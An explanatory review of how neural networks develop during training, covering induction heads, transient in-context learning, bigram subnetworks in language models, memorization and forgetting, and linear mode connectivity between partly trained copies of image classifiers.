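The strong pattern reaches half its target at 1.04τ and the weak one at 3.45τ. The ratio of these times is 3.3, and it approaches four as the starting value shrinks. The total squared error drops from 17 to about 1 by 1.5τ, changes little until 2τ, and then falls to zero as the network learns the weak pattern. The loss curve therefore appears to have two stages, but the equation for the weak pattern doesn't include the strong one, which stays at 4 throughout the second stage.

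The patterns are fully independent only if they start out using perpendicular directions among the hidden units. When the weights start small and random, the patterns compete somewhat, which delays learning, but the formula still came close to the simulated curves. It also came close for a nonlinear network, though Saxe and colleagues expect the fit to depend on the task.

Even when a network has fewer hidden units than patterns, it keeps the early ones, because the only stable solution retains the strongest patterns, which the network also learns first. Weight decay also favors the strongest patterns. If it pulls each weight toward zero with strength μ, the equation becomes τ da/dt = 2a(s − μ − a), so each learned pattern ends up weaker by μ, and the network never learns patterns with s below μ.

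### A circuit that needs other parts first

Transformers can learn from information in their input without changing their weights, an ability called in-context learning. One circuit behind this ability continues repeated sequences. After A B C A B, it predicts C because C followed B last time.

Barez and colleagues describe how the circuit does this with two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information about each token (a word or piece of a word) to the next position, so the position of C also contains the information that B came before it. At the final B, an induction head in a later layer uses this information to attend to C and copy it to the output.

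Induction heads form abruptly, around when in-context learning improves sharply. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found no scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay that could explain the timing. The paper also compared a model's predictions before and after the change on one paragraph of *Harry Potter*. When a repeated token was followed by something different from last time, the model had become worse at predicting what came next. This check is anecdotal, but it shows how a new circuit can worsen some of a model's earlier predictions without removing whatever produced them, since every circuit adds to the same scores for the next token.

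In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why the change is so abrupt. They trained a two-layer transformer to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained two labelled characters, then a third that matched one of them. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the network had to find the matching character and copy its label.

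Accuracy first plateaued at about 50%. With five possible labels, guessing at random would have given 20%, so the network had already learned to choose one of the two labels in the input. Then accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99%.

Singh and colleagues isolated the causes by clamping, which means fixing part of the network's internal activity at the correct values throughout training while the rest learns. They found three parts that have to develop together:

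- a first layer that copies information from the previous position
- a match between the new character and that copied information
- a copy of the label to the output

When the first part was supplied, the sudden improvement came after about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When the whole matching operation was supplied, leaving only the copying to be learned, the loss fell smoothly from the start. The explanation resembles the one for linear networks. If the output depends on the product of three tiny quantities, the gradient for each is multiplied by the other two, so all three grow slowly until they are large enough to speed up each other's growth.

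Two theoretical papers describe the same kind of plateau. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reduces the circuit to two numbers, which measure how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token and how strongly the second layer weights a match. The loss is flat when both are near zero and drops steeply once both are around 1. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) shows that simpler solutions to a prediction task lie where the gradient is nearly zero. A network on a plateau may therefore be using a simpler solution that works fairly well, with only a weak gradient to move it away.

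In the character task, part of that simpler solution seems to carry over. The finished network still chooses between the two labels in the input, but now chooses the right one. Early in training, the first-layer heads also lowered the loss by writing directly to the output, but this contribution faded. By the end, cutting that direct path reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, while the same layer had become essential for supplying information to the induction heads.

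Training also left more induction heads than the task needed. The network got about 98% of answers right with only its strongest induction head, and about the same with all the others but not that one. Networks with a single second-layer head also learned the task, but more slowly. The extra heads helped the network learn faster, and training did not remove them afterwards, though they may still have lowered the loss slightly.

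### An ability that appears and then fades

In-context learning can also disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on a similar task, except that each of 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training. The network could either copy the label from a matching character in the input or memorize each character's label.

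A test using characters randomly relabelled 0 or 1 checked whether the network was using the input. Accuracy rose well above chance and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. Accuracy peaked only after 500,000 steps, so the ability to use the input would have looked permanent in a shorter run.

Singh and colleagues call this the opposite of grokking, since the more general solution comes first and gives way to a more specific one. A penalty on the size of the weights seemed to prevent the decline, which suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorizing all the labels. That agrees with the theory of circuit efficiency from Varma and colleagues. (A penalty that was too strong brought the decline back, but the network didn't memorize the labels either.)

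The reason memorizing should win is less clear, since both strategies give correct answers. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention always puts a little weight on the wrong positions. Because the loss keeps rewarding greater confidence, even this small error could favour memorized labels in the long run. They had not tested this explanation.

The researchers had better evidence that memorization and in-context learning compete for capacity in the network. Wider networks, which can carry more information between layers, lost in-context learning more slowly. When the researchers trained networks on tasks that only one strategy could solve, extra width helped memorization but didn't consistently help in-context learning. So the slower loss in wide networks probably came from weaker competition rather than better in-context learning.

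He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, found a similar decline in arithmetic. Each task was a rule of the form ax + by modulo 29, with its own values of a and b. The model had to work out the rule from up to 32 worked examples in its input. A six-layer model trained on 256 of the 841 possible rules learned to apply rules it had never seen in training, then lost much of that ability within 200,000 steps.

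A four-layer model trained on the same number of rules kept a better balance. A two-layer model also showed no decline, but with 256 rules it failed on unseen ones, so it is weak evidence about whether depth causes the decline. In the character task, depth made no consistent difference. He and colleagues attribute the decline to memorizing circuits that take over in a model with room to store all 256 rules. They infer this from the shape of the loss curves and did not locate the competing circuits.

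### How one strategy helps another that later displaces it

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, did locate the circuits, in a two-layer transformer trained on 12,800 characters with fixed labels. In the strategy that took over, the network had memorized which label went with each character, but it could give that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the input. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning, referred to here as "recall."

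Swapping the two labels in the input showed which strategy determined the network's answer. A network that copies the label from the matching character gives the swapped label, while a network that uses recall gives the label from training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and the network's answers gradually shifted from copying to recall.

The switch happened almost entirely in the first layer, where the heads stopped attending to the previous position and began attending to the current one. The second-layer heads, which had been the induction heads, continued to attend to a label and copy it to the output.

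Singh and colleagues exchanged layers between checkpoints and confirmed that the network had kept the second half of its old circuit and replaced the first half. Giving earlier checkpoints the fully trained network's second layer hardly changed their behaviour if they came after the initial stage, even if they still relied on copying. When later checkpoints were given the first layer from an earlier one, the network behaved as it had at that earlier point.

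The shared second layer also explains why copying appears at all. A network trained from scratch on a task that only copying could solve got stuck on a long plateau, but one that started with the second layer of a network that had finished learning recall learned quickly.

That second layer had once been part of a copying circuit, which might explain why it helped. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with second layers from a network trained only on data that required recall. Layers taken after roughly 10 million to 32 million training sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. Training on recall can therefore build parts that copying needs, but with more training those parts become too specialized.

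A small mathematical model reproduces this rise and fall. It trains four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, on the loss

(‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) · ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖²

where the starred letters are targets and each product multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the others. Copying needs a, b and c, while recall needs d, b and c. The shared b and c stand for the second layer, and a and d for the rival uses of the first. The constant μ means that copying alone can't bring the loss to zero, and the last term penalizes having both a and d.

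Singh and colleagues made d eight times as long as the other lists, so it took longer to learn. In their simulation, a, b and c grew first and the loss dropped. Then d slowly grew and drove a back to zero, while b and c stayed.

The model predicts that copying will last if μ is zero, meaning that copying works as well as recall in the long run. To make matching easier, the real networks were trained on inputs where the matching character was exactly the same image as the one to label. Copying then persisted in both the two-layer network and a 12-layer one. This supports the explanation because the change to the data was derived from the model rather than found by trial and error.

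The finished network's method of recall seems more complex than necessary. A one-layer transformer can learn recall, yet removing the first layer's influence on where the second-layer heads attend cut the finished network's accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%, with chance at 50%. This dependence on the first layer could be left over from the copying circuit. That explanation is in doubt, however, because in the experiment on recall alone, a network with no copying stage also developed a second layer suited to working with the first. Comparing finished networks with and without a copying stage would show whether the dependence is inherited.

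### Measuring when a solution becomes simpler

Most circuits are harder to separate than these, so researchers also look for stages by measuring the whole network. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used the local learning coefficient. It measures a solution's effective complexity by how precisely training has to set the weights.

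Near a solution, the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss make up a region. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient, though there can also be a logarithmic factor. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight can take any value, so the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2.

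Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient by letting the weights drift randomly near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rose on average. A small rise means a low coefficient. Strictly, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint in the middle of training usually isn't at one, but their estimates were stable throughout training.

The boundaries between stages mark where the coefficient levelled off. A small language model learned simple word statistics in the early stages. Previous-token heads formed in the next stage and induction heads in the one after that, so at least in this model, induction heads formed after the previous-token heads they depend on.

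A falling coefficient is harder to interpret. Take a linear unit with ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, trained on squared error with independent inputs. While the unit is in use, the coefficient is 5, because the data fix ten combinations of its weights. If the unit should contribute nothing and its outgoing weight is zero, the coefficient is 1/2, whether the ten incoming weights are also zero or still hold their old values. The coefficient can therefore show that a network has stopped depending on a circuit, but not whether training deleted the circuit or only muted it.

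Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used the coefficient to explain why a general solution might come first and then fade. They trained transformers to predict the next output in sequences of input-output pairs, where each sequence followed one of a fixed set of linear rules. A network could estimate the rule afresh each time, which also works for new rules, or it could memorize the set and pick the rule that fitted best. With an intermediate number of rules, the transformers first moved towards estimation and later specialized in the memorized set.

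Their explanation borrows a formula from Bayesian statistics. With n training samples, Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lower value of approximately

n · L + λ ln n

where L is the solution's loss and λ its coefficient. Suppose that memorizing lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises the coefficient by 20. At 1,000 samples, it gains 10 and costs 138, so the general method wins. At 100,000 samples, it gains 1,000 and costs 230. The preference switches at about 20,000.

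Carroll and colleagues report that their estimates of the coefficient support this account. However, the formula describes inference over all possible weights, and applying it to gradient descent is still an analogy. It also predicts only which solution should be favoured at each point, not what happens to the weights of the losing solution.

Networks can also become simpler as they improve. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers. They tracked its local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity. The coefficient rose while the network learned to sort, then levelled off while both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. When the heads divided the numbers between them, the coefficient fell and the loss decreased slightly.

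The division appeared even without weight decay, though it was weaker and less clean, so weight decay is not the only thing that can remove overlap between parts of a network.

The change went further on lists whose numbers were closer together. One head's share of the numbers gradually shrank as the other took over. The first head then began to lower the scores of the numbers that the other head was copying, a behavior Urdshals and Urdshals call copy-suppression. Averaging out the first head's output left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss slightly, so the head was still useful, though it no longer did its original job.

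That last change was hard to reverse. A network that had divided the numbers switched to copy-suppression when trained further on closely spaced lists, but a network that already used copy-suppression kept it when trained further on the original lists. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that the lower coefficient reflects a broader low-loss region, which is harder to leave. They also note that a head can lose its numbers gradually but can't regain them as gradually.

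### What separates addition, reuse and replacement

The cases with a known mechanism fall into three groups, and one network can belong to more than one of them:

| Earlier part | What happened to it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Strong pattern in a linear network | Stayed the same | Addition |
| Previous-token heads | Supply information to the induction heads | Reuse |
| Second-layer heads in the network that switched to recall | Still copy labels, now for recall | Reuse |
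| First-layer heads in the same network | Attend to their own position instead of the previous one | Replacement |
| One head's copying in the sorting network | The other head took it over | Replacement |

A part the network learns early stays unchanged when the later part corrects different errors and doesn't need the same weights. In the linear network, the strong pattern remains just as useful after the network learns the weak one, so any change to the strong pattern would raise the loss.

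A network reuses an earlier circuit when a later solution needs an operation that the circuit already performs. Removing the circuit would then damage the later solution, so gradient descent preserves the circuit as long as the solution depends on it.

A later solution replaces an earlier one only if it is better and the two interfere with each other. For example, a first-layer head can't attend fully to both the previous position and its own, so recall could strengthen only as copying weakened. The replaced solution can be the more general one, as when in-context learning fades, or the more specific one, as in grokking. Which solution remains depends on which one the loss and any penalty on the weights ultimately favour.

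None of these experiments shows that replacement was complete. Singh and colleagues showed that the first-layer heads changed function, but a weak trace of the old attention pattern might remain. They could test for this by training the finished network on a task that only copying can solve, and comparing how quickly it learns with how quickly a network that learned recall without ever copying does.

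## What happens to the word statistics that language models learn first?

Language models start with crude solutions too, learning how common each word is and which words tend to follow which before they can use a whole sentence. Memorized sums become redundant once a network can add, but these word statistics stay useful, because even a good model's predictions must reflect the fact that "York" often follows "New". Training might therefore be expected to preserve them in some form.

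### From single words to longer sequences

The simplest prediction of the next word ignores the context and goes by how often each word occurs. A bigram prediction also takes account of the current word:

P(next | current) = count(current, next) / count(current)

If "New" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "York" follows it 300 times, the bigram probability of "York" after "New" is 0.3. An n-gram prediction uses the previous n − 1 words in the same way, so a 5-gram prediction uses the previous four.

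*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared such predictions with those of 1,418 checkpoints from models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Most of the models were transformers, but some used Mamba or RWKV, two designs that carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. The test words came from ordinary sentences that were not in the training data.

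Early in training, the models' probabilities matched single-word frequencies best. The match with bigrams peaked next, then the match with longer sequences of up to five words. All the models went through these stages in the same order. Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 small models, six of each of three designs, on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across designs. The task and the data therefore seem to determine the order of the stages more than the design does, although the Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained for only 4,000 steps.

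*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found a similar progression using sequences of any length. In models of 1 to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, an open model family with published checkpoints, the agreement between predictions and sequence counts from the training text rose during an early phase and peaked near the end of that phase. The models' use of long contexts kept improving afterwards.

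As the models' predictions came to match the statistics of longer sequences better, they matched those of shorter ones less well, and this decline was greater in larger models. The decline doesn't show that the models discarded the simpler statistics. A prediction based on five words will differ from a bigram prediction whenever the other words matter, even if the bigram counts still contribute to it.

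Michaelov and colleagues therefore tested whether word frequency still had an effect of its own. They predicted each model's log-probabilities from word frequency, 5-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context. When the effect of frequency peaked, these three measures explained 86% to 98% of the variation. After the first steps of training, they always explained at least half. Late in training, the models still gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts alone would predict.

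That looks like a remnant of the first stage, but a model that never went through that stage might do the same. Most five-word sequences are rare, so their counts are unreliable, and relying partly on word frequency improves its predictions.

### Isolating a bigram subnetwork

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched inside language models for a small set of weights that makes bigram predictions by itself. They froze the model's weights and gave each weight w an adjustable number m. The model then ran with every w replaced by

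w · σ(m / T)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and T is a temperature. All the m's started at zero, so every weight began at half strength. As training lowered the temperature, σ(m / T) moved towards 0 or 1, and each weight ended up either removed or back at its original value. The result is a mask that says which weights to keep.

Only the m's changed during this search. They changed so as to minimize

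mismatch with the bigram probabilities + λ · average mask value

where λ sets the price of keeping weights. A higher λ produces a smaller subnetwork. The mask left out the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the model's input and output, so those always stayed in place.

Chang and Bergen judged the result by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of about 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of the 805 million outside the embeddings, had surprisals that correlated with bigram surprisals at r = 0.959. For the whole model, the correlation was only 0.632. At every model size from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the match stopped improving once the subnetwork had roughly 10 million weights.

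### The subnetwork outlasts the bigram stage

Chang and Bergen repeated the search at 16 checkpoints of Pythia 1B. The bigram subnetwork matched the bigram probabilities best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the whole model had passed its bigram stage. So the model kept learning about word pairs after its predictions had begun to depend on more than the current word.

The search still found a good bigram subnetwork at the end of training (step 143,000), but it needed more weights to reach the same accuracy. The best subnetwork of 500,000 weights had an estimated correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at the end, so the share of variation explained (the correlation squared) fell from 90% to 84%. The subnetwork also spread out. The first feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, held more of the subnetwork's weights than any other layer at every checkpoint,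 but by the end 17.9% of the subnetwork's weights were in attention layers.

The bigram subnetwork was searched for separately at each checkpoint, and checkpoints were compared only by which layers its weights were in. The results therefore show that the model contained some bigram subnetwork throughout, but not that it consisted of the same weights from step 4,000 to the end.

The finished models depended heavily on these weights. When Chang and Bergen removed the bigram subnetwork, performance dropped about as much as when they removed a slightly larger set of weights chosen to reproduce the full model's predictions. The models' output became a single repeated token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. In Pythia 1B, 38% of the bigram subnetwork was also in the set chosen to reproduce the full model's predictions, about 15 times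 the overlap expected by chance.

### New uses for old weights?

Chang and Bergen suggest that the subnetwork became less compact because later training partly "exapted" its weights. Biologists use the word for a trait that takes on a new function. On this view, weights that once supported bigram predictions now also support more nuanced ones, which makes the old function harder to extract cleanly.

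The damage from ablation fits that suggestion and shows that the weights are still in use. It is weaker evidence that later predictions build on the bigram computation, because the first layer converts the current token into a form that later layers use. In GPT-2 large, the first layer reduced the typical rotation needed to align the model's activity with its next-token predictions from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. Breaking that conversion would disrupt every later layer, whether or not the weights had ever served a simpler function. The loss of compactness could also have other causes, such as the same information spreading over more weights.

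A more basic problem is that the search can find bigram subnetworks in untrained models. The table gives the correlations that Chang and Bergen obtained with λ set to zero, so the mask could keep any number of weights.

| Model | Trained model | Untrained model | Untrained layers with trained embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.965 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.986 |
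| GPT-2 small, retrained | 0.987 | 0.759 | 0.974 |

An untrained layer has so many weights that a search can find some subset that roughly produces the target behavior. Random layers worked about as well as trained ones in both Pythia models when the trained embeddings were kept. In Pythia 1B, even a single linear transformation from the input embeddings to the output reached 0.936. Much of what the model keeps about word pairs may therefore be in its embeddings, which the mask did not change.

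The sparse subnetworks are better evidence than the unrestricted ones. When Chang and Bergen limited the number of weights, untrained models did worse than trained ones, and the ablations show that the selected weights matter to the finished model. But for models with trained embeddings and random layers, they report results only without that limit, so it is unclear how much of the 0.959 in Pythia 1B reflects what its layers learned.

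Reuse is more plausible than a muted circuit, since the weights are active and important. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction internally and then corrects it, so their result isn't evidence of muting. The case for reuse would be more convincing if the finished model were shown to depend on the same weights that were selected at step 4,000.

### Grammar errors that last

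If early word statistics keep influencing a model, they might leave it with lasting mistakes. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) looked for such mistakes in a 12-layer model with the OPT architecture, trained on 100 million words. They tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs in each of 67 grammar categories. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, and a model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one.

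For each category, they compared the model's average preference in the first 30% of checkpoints with that in the last 30%:

| Early preference | Late preference | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 34 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 |

One of the 24 had turned right by the last five checkpoints. Most of the large shifts came early, and Manna and colleagues argue that the model's main grammatical structure had formed by about step 6,000 of 30,800.

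They propose that misleading bigrams cause the lasting errors. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical, but "Patrick is about to talk to" is missing an object. In a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. The word "to" is roughly three times as likely after "irritating" as after "about", which offsets little of that difference. A bigram model therefore favours the wrong sentence by about 216 to 1. To get the pair right, a language model has to outweigh that ratio at the end of the sentence, where the object is missing.

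Manna and colleagues judged by hand whether bigrams would favour the sentence that the model preferred. They set aside ten of the 24 lasting errors because the two kinds of sentence barely differed in probability or made a poor comparison. They judged that 12 of the other 14 fitted, as did all 30 usable categories that the model got right throughout. However, they knew the model's answers when they made these judgements, sometimes counted three-word patterns as support, and had not yet built a bigram model to check them against.

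Manna and colleagues didn't trace any of the wrong preferences to a circuit, so the pattern is evidence only about the model's behaviour. An early bigram circuit might still be producing these preferences, but a circuit that formed later could produce them just as well, because the training text contains the same misleading bigrams throughout.

A lasting error also doesn't have to mean that an early structure resists change. "About" really is much more likely than "irritating" after "Patrick is", and a model that stopped expecting it would have a higher training loss. The missing object doesn't change the model's predictions enough. The model may not have learned the long-distance rule yet. Similarly, it is unsurprising that no category went from right to wrong, because the training text mostly continues to support a correct preference.

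The run was also too short to show that the errors are permanent. The listed settings raise the learning rate gradually over 32,000 steps, which is longer than the whole run, so the rate was apparently still rising at the last checkpoint. If the rise was linear, weight decay alone would have left an unused weight at about 74% of its original size, so even an unused bigram circuit would have had little time to fade. The result comes from a single random seed, and GPT-2, which had far more training text, did better on the benchmark overall.

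### Components that keep or change their roles

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, also followed individual components through training, in OLMo-7B, an open language model with 1,024 attention heads. They ran sentences that state facts, such as the capital of Canada, through 40 checkpoints and the finished model, and traced which heads contributed noticeably to each predicted token. They called a head "general" if it contributed across whole sentences. Other heads contributed only around the subject and the answer, only to answers of one kind, or only to the answer for a single fact.

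Contributing heads increased from 113 at the first checkpoint to 423 in the finished model, and general heads increased from 94 to 233. Specialized heads were rare at first but became much more common. So the model mostly added components to this task, while its existing general heads tended to stay general.

From one checkpoint to the next, a general head had a 95% chance of keeping its role. A head specialized in single facts had only a 48% chance of keeping its role and a 29% chance of no longer contributing at all. Even at 95%, only about 14% of the general heads would keep their role at all 40 checkpoints if the changes were independent. Some of this turnover may be an artefact of the cut-off, because a head whose contribution hovers around it seems to change roles repeatedly.

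The 32 feed-forward layers looked steadier than the attention heads. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this may be partly because each layer has so many neurons that it almost always contributes something. The neurons inside a layer could change completely while the layer kept its general role.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives another reason for caution. In five other models, Li and Subramani identified the attention heads and feed-forward layers that mattered most for each of six tasks, then switched them off. With one method of finding circuits, this reduced accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit, and with a second method by 5.4 points more. For circuits made of individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. A head that stays "general" may therefore be one that nearly every task needs,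 so its generality is weak evidence that it preserves a particular early solution.

They also tracked a smaller OLMo model through pretraining. The model used the same components across different examples of a task most consistently within the first 32 billion tokens, and less consistently after that. This agrees with the shift from general to specialized heads in OLMo-7B.

Neither result covers the bigram stage itself. The first OLMo-7B checkpoint that Hakimi and colleagues used came after 20 billion tokens, whereas the bigram subnetwork in Pythia 1B was at its best after about 8 billion. If OLMo-7B developed at a similar pace, it had already passed its simplest stages by that checkpoint.

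### Do memorized passages fade?

Language models memorize specific passages as well as general statistics. Unlike common word pairs, a passage may appear during only one stretch of training, so later batches may not reinforce the model's memory of it.

*Hubble* (2025) tested the effect of timing by inserting chosen passages into the training text at different points. Recall of passages inserted 256 times rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended, and then declined. At the end of training, models trained on the passages only early recalled them less well than models trained on them late.

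Language models may never completely forget the text they memorize. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that forgetting slows exponentially and that the amount of text still remembered approaches a baseline. Part of that baseline could be text that a good model would guess without having seen it, so the baseline doesn't directly measure how much memorized text remains.

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, likewise concludes that models gradually forget earlier data unless they see it again. It also cites evidence that models memorize new passages most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training. At the beginning, they may not yet have learned enough about language to store a passage word for word. A trained model may therefore lack the earliest passages partly because it never memorized them well.

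Some of the evidence doesn't point to an effect of order. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that the passages a finished model had memorized were spread roughly evenly across the training sequence. This may be compatible with the *Hubble* result, because passages that models memorize from ordinary web text often occur many times, and a passage from an early batch may have come up again later. *Hubble* controlled when its passages appeared, so it is the better test of whether early memorization lasts without repetition.

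Repetition probably explains the contrast with bigrams too, since common word pairs appear in almost every batch. Being in an early layer evidently doesn't protect what a model has learned from later training. Pythia models keep much of their bigram subnetwork in the first layer, but Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* that the lower layers of these models were the most involved in both memorizing and forgetting passages.

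A model may still retain information about a passage it no longer reproduces. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked email addresses that a model had memorized. Some became impossible to extract as training continued, then became extractable again at later checkpoints when new training data shared short sequences of tokens with them. The model also reproduced some addresses that it could not reproduce right after seeing them, so it had learned something from them even when it could not yet reproduce them.

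The sudden return of a whole address suggests that the model had kept some trace of it, although the model may also have relearned part of it from the overlapping text. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning can bring private information back, uses "hidden" only to describe behaviour and does not imply that the information is either deleted or intact.

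## How early in training is the final solution fixed?

In a language model, it is hard to tell whether an early bigram circuit lasts or whether training keeps rebuilding it. Researchers can instead look for the point at which the outcome of training is settled, without tracking individual circuits. They copy a partly trained network, train the copies separately and compare the results. If the copies reach the same solution after sharing only the first 3% of training, whatever the network learned in that 3% might seem permanent.

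The copies never end up with identical weights, so "the same place" needs a definition.

### The barrier between two networks

Take two networks of the same design, with weights W₁ and W₂. Averaging each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other gives a third network, halfway between them. Other mixtures, αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ with α between 0 and 1, give the rest of the straight line that joins the two. The barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the average of the losses at its ends:

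barrier = max over α of L(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½ · (L(W₁) + L(W₂))

If the barrier is about zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity. A basin is a region of weight space where a low-loss path can join any two networks. Most experiments test whether two networks share a basin by checking the straight line between them.

For a small example, suppose a network with two hidden units has to return the size of a number without its sign. Its output is

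max(0, u₁x) + max(0, u₂x)

Network A has the weights (1, −1), so its first unit handles positive numbers and its second handles negative ones. Network B has the weights (−1, 1), so its units swap roles. Both networks give the correct outputs for the training inputs 1 and −1, so their squared error is 0. A mixture of three quarters A and one quarter B has the weights (0.5, −0.5) and outputs 0.5 for both inputs, for an error of 0.25. An equal mixture has the weights (0, 0) and always outputs 0, for an error of 1, so the barrier is 1 − 0 = 1.

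But A and B compute exactly the same function, so a barrier can separate two networks that differ only in which unit computes which feature. This complicates most conclusions researchers have drawn from barriers.

### Copying a partly trained network

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers for k steps and made two copies of each. They trained both copies to the end on the same images, but with a different random order and different random alterations for each copy. Then they measured the barrier between the copies, using the error rate instead of the loss, and treated anything under 2 percentage points as no barrier.

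With k at zero, the copies share only their starting weights. In every network except LeNet, a small one for handwritten digits, the error along the line then rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier shrank as k grew, and on test images it vanished early in training:

| Network | Images | Shared training needed | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (digits) | None | Untrained | 1.7% |
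| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.5% | About 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% | About 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (larger photographs) | 16% | About 33% | About 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% | About 55% | About 24% |

(On the training images, ResNet-50 needed longer, and Inception-v3 still had a barrier at the latest k that Frankle and colleagues tried.)

A larger k also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could explain the lower barriers. To test this, Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 a full-length training run whatever the value of k. The barriers were the same as when the copies trained only for the remaining steps.

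When the barrier between copies vanished, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 were still closer to their random starting weights than to their final ones. The final distance between the two copies of each network was more than half the distance a network moves over its whole training. Any mixture of the two copies' weights was still as accurate as either copy, so a basin can evidently be very wide.

Frankle and colleagues also found that small subnetworks depend on this early stretch. They trained ResNet-20 and repeatedly pruned its smallest weights until 16.8% were left, then set the surviving weights back to earlier values and trained the subnetwork alone. It ended up 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network when the weights were set back to step 0, but matched it when they were set back to around step 500 of 63,000. Copies of the subnetwork trained from that later point also no longer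 had a barrier between them. Something useful had therefore formed in those weights by step 500, though not a finished circuit, because the full network still got about 30% of test images wrong at that step. The researchers also chose which weights to keep from their values at the end of training, so the experiment can't show that the early network already relied on them.

### What keeps changing after the barrier vanishes

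Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, repeated the copying experiment and at the same time tracked how the network responded to training. Their measure was the neural tangent kernel. For a network f with a single output, the kernel of two examples x and x′ is

κ(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂w · ∂f(x′)/∂w

where the sum runs over all the weights w. It describes how learning spreads from one example to another. A small training step on x′ changes the output for x by about −η · κ(x, x′) · g, where η is the learning rate and g is the derivative of the loss on x′ with respect to the output. If two pictures of dogs have a large kernel value, training on one changes the answer to the other. In a linear model the kernel never changes, but in a network that is learning new features it does.

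In ResNet-20, the barrier fell almost to zero if the copies shared the first two to five of 200 epochs. The kernel changed very quickly over the same period, then kept changing at a slower, roughly constant speed, even when Fort and colleagues never lowered the learning rate.

To test whether later changes to the kernel mattered, researchers froze it at different points and trained the network from there as a linear model. Freezing the kernel at epoch 3 or 4 gave an error at most a third of that from the untrained network's kernel. To match ordinary training, they had to freeze it between epoch 30 and epoch 90. The network therefore kept developing useful features through the first 15% to 45% of training, long after its basin was settled.

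Copies in the same basin also classified some test images differently. Fort and colleagues found that copies disagreed less the later they had separated, even among copies with no barrier between them. Frankle and colleagues found no relation in their full-sized networks between the barrier and the number of images that the copies classified differently. The two groups measured disagreement differently, since Fort and colleagues corrected for the networks' error rates.

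### Separate basins and separate strategies

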